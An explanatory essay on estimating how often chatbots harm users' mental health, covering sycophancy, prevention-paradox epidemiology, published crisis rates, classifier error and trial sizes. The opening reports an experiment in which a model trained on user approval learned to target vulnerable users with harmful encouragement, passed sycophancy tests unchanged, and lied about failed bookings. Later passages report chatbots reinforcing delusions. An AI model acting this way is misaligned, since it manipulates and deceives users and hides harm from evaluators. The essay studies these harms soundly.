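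This happens because the training rewards users' approval. A model scores highest if it can tell the two groups apart and encourage only the 2%, who approve of encouragement when the other 98% don't. It can learn to do this without anyone intending the harm or identifying vulnerable people in advance.

The harmful behaviour is also hard to detect. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations, about 980 would look fine. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in a flight-booking task it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of booking.

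Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed the feedback those users gave. Real feedback is noisier, and vulnerable users may not reward harmful advice so consistently. The experiment gives developers a reason to check how a model treats vulnerable users after training on user feedback, but it does not show that any released chatbot targets such users.

### Rose's prevention paradox

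Finding and protecting vulnerable users, the obvious response to concentrated harm, can miss most of the cases. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (2001, first published in 1985) that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

Rose's example was Down's syndrome. In his figures, the risk was at least 13 per 1,000 births for mothers aged 40 or over, compared with 0.7 per 1,000 for mothers under 30. But the older mothers had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies, while the younger ones had 78% of births and about half of the affected babies. Rose called one consequence the *prevention paradox*, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part.

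Rose also distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's overall rate. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would not appear as a cause because the healthy people smoked too. Similarly, if all popular chatbots are sycophantic, comparing users who develop delusions with users who do not could reveal the effects of isolation, sleeplessness or past illness but miss the effect of sycophancy. To see that effect, researchers would have to compare chatbots that differ in sycophancy, or the same chatbot before and after its sycophancy changed.

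He was also sceptical about predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease study, the 15% of men with the main risk factors had 32% of the heart attacks over five years. The other 68% of attacks were among men outside this group, and 93% of the men in it had no heart attack in that time.

### A small shift at the extreme

A tiny change in everyone can noticeably increase the number of extreme cases. Suppose distress follows a bell curve, and people reach a crisis when their distress is at least three standard deviations above the average. In a million people, 1,350 would be in crisis. If a chatbot raises everyone's distress by 0.05 standard deviations, that number rises to 1,589, an increase of 18%.

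| Threshold, in standard deviations above average | People beyond it per million, before | After a shift of 0.05 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 519,900 | 4% |
| 1 | 158,700 | 171,100 | 8% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 25,590 | 12% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,589 | 18% |
| 4 | 32 | 39 | 23% |

As the threshold becomes more extreme, a shift pushes fewer extra people past it, but the percentage increase grows. This happens because a bell curve drops so steeply far from the average that many people are just short of the threshold compared with the few beyond it. With the threshold at three standard deviations from the average, the same shift that would barely be noticeable in an average adds 239 crises per million users.

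The 18% figure depends on the shape of the curve's tail, where there is least data. A logistic distribution looks much like a bell curve but has a thicker tail, and it gives an increase of only 9%. As with the rent cap votes, either increase also requires the people near the threshold to be among those who move.

The 239 extra people were all already close to a crisis, so a doctor who met them would see vulnerable individuals. But the cause was a change that affected everybody, and the developer could prevent these crises by reversing that change, without knowing who the 239 were.

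### Which group produces most of the cases

Whether vulnerable or ordinary users account for most of the harm depends on a number that is very hard to measure. If 1% of a million users are vulnerable, and the chatbot gives each of them an extra 1 in 100 risk of some severe outcome, that produces 100 cases.

| Extra risk to each of the other 99% | Cases among the vulnerable 1% | Cases among the other 99% | Share from the other 99% |
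|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% |

Vulnerable users face 50 times the risk of ordinary users in one row and 1,000 times in the other. The two groups would produce equal numbers of cases if the risk were 99 times as high, because there are 99 ordinary users for each vulnerable one.

The right response depends on how much risk other users face. Safeguards that prevented 70% of the cases among vulnerable users would prevent 64% of all cases if the risk to everyone else were 1 in 100,000, but only 23% if it were 1 in 5,000. At the higher risk, making the model slightly less sycophantic for everyone could do more good than a very accurate system for detecting people in crisis. Developers can do both, and Rose thought many diseases would need both approaches.

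### Vulnerability that comes and goes

The calculation treats the vulnerable 1% as a fixed group. This is reasonable for some traits, such as a history of psychosis, but people can also become vulnerable. The man who has hardly slept for a week was not vulnerable a month ago. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that risk often builds over days or weeks of conversation, as users lose sleep, withdraw from other people and narrow their attention to the chatbot. Heavy use can cause each of these changes, and each can make the next conversation riskier.

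Reported cases include people with and without a known history of mental illness. Morrin describes a 25-year-old man, previously diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, who died after a chatbot encouraged his anger at its developer. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, but he survived.

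If users move in and out of vulnerability, researchers may attribute the same harm to vulnerable users or to ordinary ones, depending on when they measure vulnerability. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable at any time, each spell lasts four weeks and strikes at random, and all the harm happens during these spells. About 12% of users would have at least one spell in a year. A January survey would identify the 1% who were vulnerable then, but their spells at that time would account for only about one in 13 of the year's cases of harm. Researchers who relied on the survey would attribute more than 90% of the harm to ordinary users. If they instead checked each person's state just before the harm occurred, they would attribute all of it to vulnerable users.

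Safeguards based on a diagnosis or a sign-up questionnaire would also miss most of these people. A system that monitors changes, such as someone suddenly chatting all night, is more likely to find them, but Morrin cautions that two people in very different mental states can write similar messages. He wants tests to include simulated users who begin with no apparent vulnerability, as well as those with conditions such as psychosis or depression.

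### Data that could settle the question

The key missing figure is how much a chatbot raises the risk for people who are not vulnerable when they use it. Collections of harmful conversations cannot provide this because they include only people who came to harm. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients who agree donate their transcripts, which researchers could link to records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. To compare the two situations in the table, researchers would also need the same records for users who stayed well, with repeated measurements of things like sleep and social contact from before any harm occurred.

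Researchers would also have to separate the extra risk from the risk these people face anyway. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary users would suffer the outcome in a year without the chatbot, a randomised comparison would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra risk of 1 in 5,000. To detect an extra risk of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 158 million in each group. The smaller study could therefore provide good evidence against the view that ordinary users produce most cases, but it could not measure how small their extra risk is.

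A developer could learn more by testing a change it already wanted to make, such as a less sycophantic model. It could give the new model to a random selection of users who have agreed to take part, and compare their severe outcomes with those of participants who keep the old one. If the difference is almost entirely among people who were isolated, sleepless or unwell just beforehand, protecting those people should come first. If many of the prevented cases are among people who had shown no such signs, the developer would have to make the model safer for everyone.

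## Counting rare crises among users, and finding which ones the system caused

Comparing severe outcomes under two models requires counting those outcomes. AI companies have so far published how often signs of a crisis appear in conversations, which is easier to observe. In the two main datasets, from OpenAI and Anthropic, crises make up a tiny share of use but involve many people. Neither company knows how many of those people would have been in crisis without a chatbot.

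### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of its weekly users showed each of three kinds of warning sign. Platformer converted these rates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
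| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The two suicide rates use different definitions. The share of users includes only explicit indicators, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the number of such messages per affected user.

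OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed, but it doesn't appear to have updated them. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning, which comes to 1.35 million people a week among 900 million users. With 1.2 billion users it would be 1.8 million, but only if the rate stayed the same as hundreds of millions of people joined.

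OpenAI's later *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of test conversations for grading a model's replies, rather than measuring how often crises occur among users. All 1,215 conversations are synthetic, and more than a quarter are emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports the developers' warning that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how often those topics come up in ChatGPT.

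The three rates describe users, not the chatbot's replies. In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and a model update had cut by 65% the rate at which replies about self-harm and suicide fell short of its guidelines. Even if every reply met the guidelines, many of the same people would still write about suicide, and the 0.15% rate might hardly change.

In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research lab, published a test of how AI models reply to people in crisis, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model versions and 157 simulated users. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, and the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. If 840,000 people a week show signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of 1.2 billion), the newest models' rates would mean that between 17,000 and 300,000 of them had their beliefs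 reinforced. But Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, so the real number could be outside this range. The estimate also includes some people who would be no worse off after receiving a bad reply.

Almost nobody outside OpenAI can check its prevalence figures. Steven Adler, who led safety projects there until late 2024, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). The subtitle of OpenAI's announcement advertises a 65–80% reduction in undesired replies. But a company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have volunteered that more than a million of its users show signs of planning suicide each week.

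### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small AI model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from none to severe. It also rated how vulnerable the user seemed.

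About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. This category includes replies that provide fabricated information as well as replies that confirm a delusion, so not all of these users were deluded. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate danger to the user's safety, was over four times as common, at about one conversation in 300.

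The researchers also looked for *actualised* distortion, meaning signs that the potential harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money. Another 0.018% showed actualised distortion of actions, often because a user regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

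The researchers checked for actual distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential to distort beliefs, and moderate potential was much more common. Dividing 0.048 by 0.076, which gives nearly two-thirds, therefore doesn't show how many of the severe cases led to harm. The researchers describe about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If those are all the ones they found, about one in ten showed actual distortion.

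Even an actualised case does not prove that Claude caused the belief. A user who thanks Claude for opening their eyes may have been nearly convinced already, or might have found the same encouragement in an online forum. The transcript is good evidence that Claude took part, but it does not show what the user would have believed otherwise.

The rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use, the rate was below 1%. Because the overall rate depends on the mix of subjects, it is a poor guide to the rates of other chatbots. If relationships and lifestyle made up 5% of one service's conversations and 20% of another's, an 8% rate in that subject would add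 0.4 percentage points to the first service's overall rate and 1.6 to the second's, even if both gave identical replies.

Sharma and colleagues nevertheless calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This shows that a small rate can mean many conversations, but they expect the rate to differ between companies.

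In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Ratings were well below average when the user's actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because many of those users expressed regret. A developer who uses ratings to look for harm is therefore most likely to miss it when the user still believes the falsehood.

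The ratings don't prove that users preferred the distorting replies, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody asked the same users to rate a more careful alternative. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. Selecting replies by its scores didn't change the rate of distorting replies much.

### How a classifier distorts a low rate

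Both companies used AI classifiers because no team of people could read millions of conversations. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

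| Users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With signs | 700 | 630 |
| Without signs | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

The measured rate is 0.16%, more than double the true rate, and only 39% of the flags are correct. This is because the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand healthy users, and there are more than a thousand healthy users for every user with signs of a crisis.

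Anyone who knows how often the classifier errs can correct for this:

*true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

where the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The correction is very sensitive to tiny errors. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity flagged 0.07% of users, the true rate would depend on its specificity as follows:

| Specificity | True rate |
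|---|---|
| 100% | 0.078% |
| 99.99% | 0.067% |
| 99.97% | 0.044% |
| 99.95% | 0.022% |
| 99.93% | 0% |

A false-positive rate of 0.07% would produce the entire figure even if there were no true cases. In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says that finding a useful share of the true cases means tolerating some false alarms. Its announcement doesn't give the classifiers' error rates or mention any correction for them. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low, and readers can't tell by how much.

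The problem gets worse if a company classifies messages and then counts the users with at least one flagged message. Someone who sends 26 messages a week gives the classifier 26 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 0.26% of ordinary users every week. Real errors would probably cluster in certain users, such as a novelist writing about a paranoid character, which would lower the share.

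A company can estimate how many flags are correct by having clinicians read a random sample of them. Reviewing 400 flags would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points. Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder. In the example, it misses 70 people among more than 998,000 unflagged users, so clinicians would have to review about 14,000 of those users to find one. Clinicians might also disagree about what they read. When OpenAI's experts judged whether a model's replies were acceptable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

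Sharma and colleagues checked their classifiers against human labels. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. But by that measure, a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement. There were around 6,000 moderate cases and 1,140 severe ones, so if one moderate case in ten were wrongly rated severe, those errors would account for more than half of the severe total. The researchers say their rates are not high-precision estimates.

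Missed cases matter more when a classifier is supposed to trigger help. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports a test in which Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen accounts and used the teenagers' accounts to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. ChatGPT often alerted the parents' accounts late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, but Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Making the classifier more sensitive would catch more real emergencies but also send more parents false alarms.

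Even with a perfect classifier, researchers must decide what counts as a case. An analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, described by epocrates, found that 0.21% concerned mental health under a strict definition that required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem. According to the analysis, the share depended almost entirely on the definition used.

### People who would have been in crisis anyway

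Suppose OpenAI's figures are exactly right, and 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week. Suppose also, with an invented figure, that 2% of users went through a four-week period of planning suicide at some time in a year, whatever software they used. About 0.15% would then be planning suicide in any given week. If they all told ChatGPT about their plans, OpenAI could observe this rate even if ChatGPT had no effect. A useful comparison would need the real yearly figure for people like ChatGPT's users.

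The number of extra cases depends on the *relative risk*, which is the rate of an outcome among users divided by the rate the same people would have had without use:

*excess cases = N × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1)*

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people would have a severe crisis in a given year without the chatbot, and that using it raises this risk by 10%. Among a billion users, that would cause 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 100,000 extra crises a year, for a total of 1.1 million. A typical transcript would not show whether a crisis was one of the extra 100,000 or one of the million that would have happened anyway.

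Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people does little to show which crises chatbots caused. A 2026 survey of 1,003 young American adults, reported by The Savvy Gamer, found that those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use AI intensively. Suppose high-risk people are ten times as likely as others to have a psychotic episode, and they make up 20% of heavy users but 10% of light users. The rate of psychotic episodes would then be 47% higher among heavy users than among light users, even if chatbots had no effect.

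Individual cases are no easier to interpret. *“You’re not crazy,” the chatbot reassured the young woman* (UCSF, 2026) describes a patient at the University of California, San Francisco, who had no history of psychosis. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She had also been sleeping too little and taking prescribed stimulants, and she was prone to magical thinking. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose manic episode was due to drug use. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. In both cases, the chatbot may have made an existing problem worse, but the patient might have become ill without it.

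Lawsuits and news reports describe the worst cases but don't count the others. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of at least seven suicides linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and notes that the link alone doesn't establish that the conversations caused them. At a rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a billion users would have 100,000 suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 10% increase would mean 10,000 more deaths a year. The seven known cases are compatible with that increase, with a much smaller one, and with a chatbot that prevents more suicides than it causes.

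### How large a trial would have to be

A randomised trial avoids the problem of heavy users being different to begin with. But to detect a 10% increase in a 1-in-1,000 outcome, it would need about 1.6 million people in each group, if researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The formula for the number in each group is

*n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

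where *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates without and with the chatbot, here 0.001 and 0.0011. With 1.65 million people in each group, researchers would expect about 1,650 crises without the chatbot and 1,810 with it. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 59, so a true difference of about 165 is large enough to detect most of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected counts would be 100 and 110, and chance would easily hide the difference.

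| Baseline rate | Relative risk | Excess cases per billion users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 500,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1 million | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 10,000 | 16 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 100,000 | 235,000 |

The first and last rows have the same number of extra cases, but researchers would need only a seventh as many people to detect the effect in the last row. It is easier to detect that a chatbot doubles the risk of a rare outcome than that it slightly raises the risk of a more common one. Psychiatrists are also more likely to notice an unusual condition becoming twice as frequent than a 10% rise in crises they already see every day, so the harm that attracts attention may not be the largest.

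These are minimum sizes because they assume that the trial measures every outcome perfectly and that everyone follows their assignment. If researchers identified crises with the imperfect classifier from the earlier example, false alarms would hide much of the difference between groups, and the trial in the first row would need about 3.8 million people in each group. If half the people assigned to avoid chatbots used one anyway, the difference would halve and the trial would need roughly four times as many people. Asking people to give up chatbots for a year is also becoming less realistic as more of their work depends on chatbots.

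A company with a billion users could recruit 3.3 million people more easily than it could find out what happened to them after they closed the app, because that would usually require health records.

### What hospital records add

Two studies have searched health records for patients whose illness seemed to involve a chatbot. In one, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*). They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the full group, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse.

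Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 patients by the part the chatbot had played. In 18, it seemed to have amplified existing symptoms. In six, it had become the subject of the delusion, and in only three did it seem to have triggered new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One patient fitted none of these categories. Twenty-five of the patients had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

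But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI in harmless ways, such as looking up recipes. The researchers suggest that people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness. This is plausible and fits the idea that harm concentrates in people who are already susceptible. Alternatively, doctors may ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so hear more about chatbots.

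The resemblance between Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% and OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages is not meaningful, although they write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's. Theirs is the share of mental health patients whose doctors recorded a harmful interaction at some point in a period of more than three years, while OpenAI's figures cover signs of illness in one week, whatever caused them. The 0.013% would also be much higher if the denominator included only patients with psychosis. If these were 5% of all patients, for example, the rate would be about 0.26%.

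The timing is also weak evidence that any particular model caused the cases. In the records, 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But that period made up more than half of the study, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during it. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

In the other study, researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). PsyPost reports that they found 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. The 38 patients make up about 0.07% of those screened.

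Both studies probably miss many cases, because a doctor has to ask about chatbots and write down the answer. They may also include patients who would have deteriorated at the same time anyway. Neither compares how often chatbot users and similar non-users became ill, so neither gives a relative risk. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that existing case evidence can suggest how chatbots might cause or worsen psychosis but cannot show that they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and describes mostly theoretical arguments, tests on written scenarios and correlations.

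### Compared with what

The baseline rate in the formula depends on what people would do without the chatbot. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that even the sign of an effect can depend on which alternative the chatbot is compared with. In one set of experiments Tappin describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while YouTube and sitting alone did not reduce it. The study didn't test talking to a friend, which may reduce loneliness more than the chatbot does.

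Suppose an hour with a chatbot leaves someone 2 points better off than an hour of videos but 3 points worse off than an hour with a friend. If 80% of chatbot time replaces videos and 20% replaces time with friends, users gain 1 point per hour on average. If the split is half and half, they lose half a point. The chatbot's replies are the same in both cases, so a developer who wants to know the overall effect also has to find out what users gave up.

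Tappin makes a similar point about a study in *Science* that described sycophantic AI as harmful. The study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In its experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. In at least one experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unacceptable, and a sympathetic spouse might be more flattering than either chatbot.

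The experiment still makes the comparison a developer needs when deciding how sycophantic a model should be, since the alternative to one version of a chatbot is often another version. But it doesn't show whether people would be better off without chatbots. Someone deciding whether to let teenagers use a chatbot at all would need to know what those teenagers would do instead.

The comparison can be especially misleading for mental health treatment. People who used Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. Critics objected that being told to wait can make symptoms worse. But Tappin notes that a waiting list may be the real alternative for some people, because there are too few therapists. The trial provides little evidence about how much Therabot would help someone who would otherwise see a therapist next week.

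NPR described a woman who died by suicide in 2025, at 29, after talking to ChatGPT about her distress for months. She had hidden how serious it was from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. The chatbot may have taken away a chance to get help if she would otherwise have told one of them, but if she would have told nobody, it may have been the only place where anyone could have noticed. We can't tell which is true from the nearly 1,800 pages of conversation.

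To measure what chatbots replace, Tappin suggests time-use diaries, repeated surveys, records of online behaviour and experiments in which people stop using chatbots for a while. These methods have gaps. Online records, for example, omit a conversation that would have taken place over dinner. The alternatives to chatbots can also change as chatbots spread, because the friend someone would once have called may now be talking to one too.

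### People the chatbot helped

A chatbot can also prevent crises. Someone who calls a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it still counts towards the 0.15% of users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning, as does someone whom the chatbot made worse. Even the company may not see these successes, because a person who recovers has no reason to come back and report it.

The excess-cases formula gives only the difference between the cases a chatbot causes and those it prevents. Suppose again that a billion people would have a million crises in a year without it. Each of these situations gives a relative risk of 1.1:

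| Crises caused | Crises prevented | Total with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.1 million |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1.1 million | 1 million | 1.1 million |

In the last row, the chatbot prevents every crisis that would have happened without it and causes every one that does happen. This is extremely unlikely, but the totals from a perfect trial could not rule it out. They show only that the chatbot caused at least 100,000 crises. They also don't determine how likely it is that the chatbot caused a given user's crisis. That chance averages about 9% in the first row and 27% in the second.

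Results for separate groups can narrow the range. If a trial found that, on balance, the chatbot prevented 200,000 crises among people with no one else to talk to and caused 300,000 among people with a history of psychosis, those two figures would be more useful than the overall excess of 100,000, because the developer could keep the chatbot available to isolated users while changing how it responds to signs of psychosis.

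Subtracting the crises a system prevented from those it caused also treats them as interchangeable. This is reasonable when choosing between two versions of a model that expose the same people to similar risks, where the version with fewer suicides is better on that measure. It is less reasonable as a defence of avoidable harm. If a chatbot prevented 300,000 crises and caused 300,000 others, its relative risk would be 1, and the company could truthfully say that the chatbot had no effect on the number of crises. The 300,000 people it harmed would still have a complaint, particularly if the company could have protected them without reducing the help the chatbot gave others.

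## What a finite test can prove about a rare outcome

The crisis figures from OpenAI and Anthropic describe systems that people were already using. Before release, a developer has only a test, and the best possible result is that nobody in it suffers severe harm. Suppose 10,000 people use a new model for four weeks and none is hospitalized for a mental health crisis. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would be 360,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

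### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a user has the severe outcome during the test. The chance that one user avoids it is 1 − *p*. If users' outcomes are independent, the chance that all *n* users avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. To find the highest rate that could still plausibly produce a clean test, we set this chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

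*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If *n* independent trials produce no cases, the 95% *upper confidence bound* on the rate is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, and the bound is the highest rate still compatible with the result at that level of confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million independent trials with no cases. A rate of one in a million would still be 1,200 people out of 1.2 billion.

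The biostatistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand helped to make the rule well known in a 1983 paper. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across these series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice on the basis of one such study.

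The 95% describes how the test performs. If the true rate is above 3 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 people will be clean less than 5% of the time. The chance that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000 also depends on what else we know about the model, so it isn't necessarily 95%. A clean test also can't distinguish between very low rates. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, or 12,000 people out of 1.2 billion, the test would be clean about 90% of the time.

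When a test finds at least one case, the exact binomial bound replaces the rule of three. This bound is the rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding that many cases or fewer.

| Cases among 10,000 users | Observed rate, in people per 1.2 billion | Upper bound, in people per 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 360,000 |
| 1 | 120,000 | 569,000 |
| 2 | 240,000 | 755,000 |
| 5 | 600,000 | 1.26 million |
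| 10 | 1.2 million | 2.03 million |

A single case therefore raises the bound by less than 60%. If a developer who finds one keeps adjusting the model and retesting, enough attempts would probably produce a pass by luck, even if every version had a true rate of 3 in 10,000. Testing many subgroups creates the same problem.

### How engineers ran into the same limit

Makers of aircraft computers faced this problem decades before chatbots. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which would take more than a million years to test with one computer and 114 years with 10,000.

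Butler and Finelli also described a case in which testing could work. If a system receives only one input a month in service, but testers can run ten a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 16 days. A chatbot's text is closer to this case, because a developer can generate replies much faster than any one user would ask for them. The effects on people can't be tested this quickly, because nobody can speed up the weeks in which a user stops sleeping and withdraws from friends.

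Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should expect after seeing a program run for a long time without failing. If the observer starts with no particular view of the failure rate, the chance that the program survives another *t* hours after *t₀* clean hours is

*t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

After the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. The same formula works with users in place of hours. After 10,000 users without a severe outcome, this observer should give even odds that the next 10,000 will also have none. The chance that none of the 1.2 billion users would have one is about 1 in 120,000.

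They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who retrains a model after a bad reply has a similar problem, since retraining may change how the model answers people who were never in the test.

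*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. But self-driving cars will sometimes kill people. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a 20% lower death rate are safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

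A large chatbot company has more than enough users to run the 3 million trials needed for a one-in-a-million bound. ChatGPT has 400 times that many each week. But those people don't use a new model until it is released, and the company would also have to find out what happened to each of them.

### Many conversations from few people

The rule of three requires independent trials, and conversations with the same person are not independent. Someone who takes one reply as proof of a conspiracy is more likely than others to do the same with the next reply. Suppose a test consists of 10,000 conversations from 500 users, or 20 each, and the within-user correlation is 0.3. At a correlation of 0, one bad conversation would tell us nothing about a user's others, and at 1, each user's conversations would be all bad or all fine. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations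 as

*n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]*

where *m* is the number of conversations per user and *r* is the correlation. Here that is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 10,000 ÷ 6.7, or about 1,500. The upper bound rises from 0.03% of conversations to 0.2%.

This formula is designed for averages and is only approximate when a test finds no cases. If users' risks follow a beta distribution, which is often used to model rates that vary between people, the same test provides about as much evidence as 2,900 independent conversations. It provides at least as much as 500, however strongly each user's conversations are correlated, as long as the users are independent of one another.

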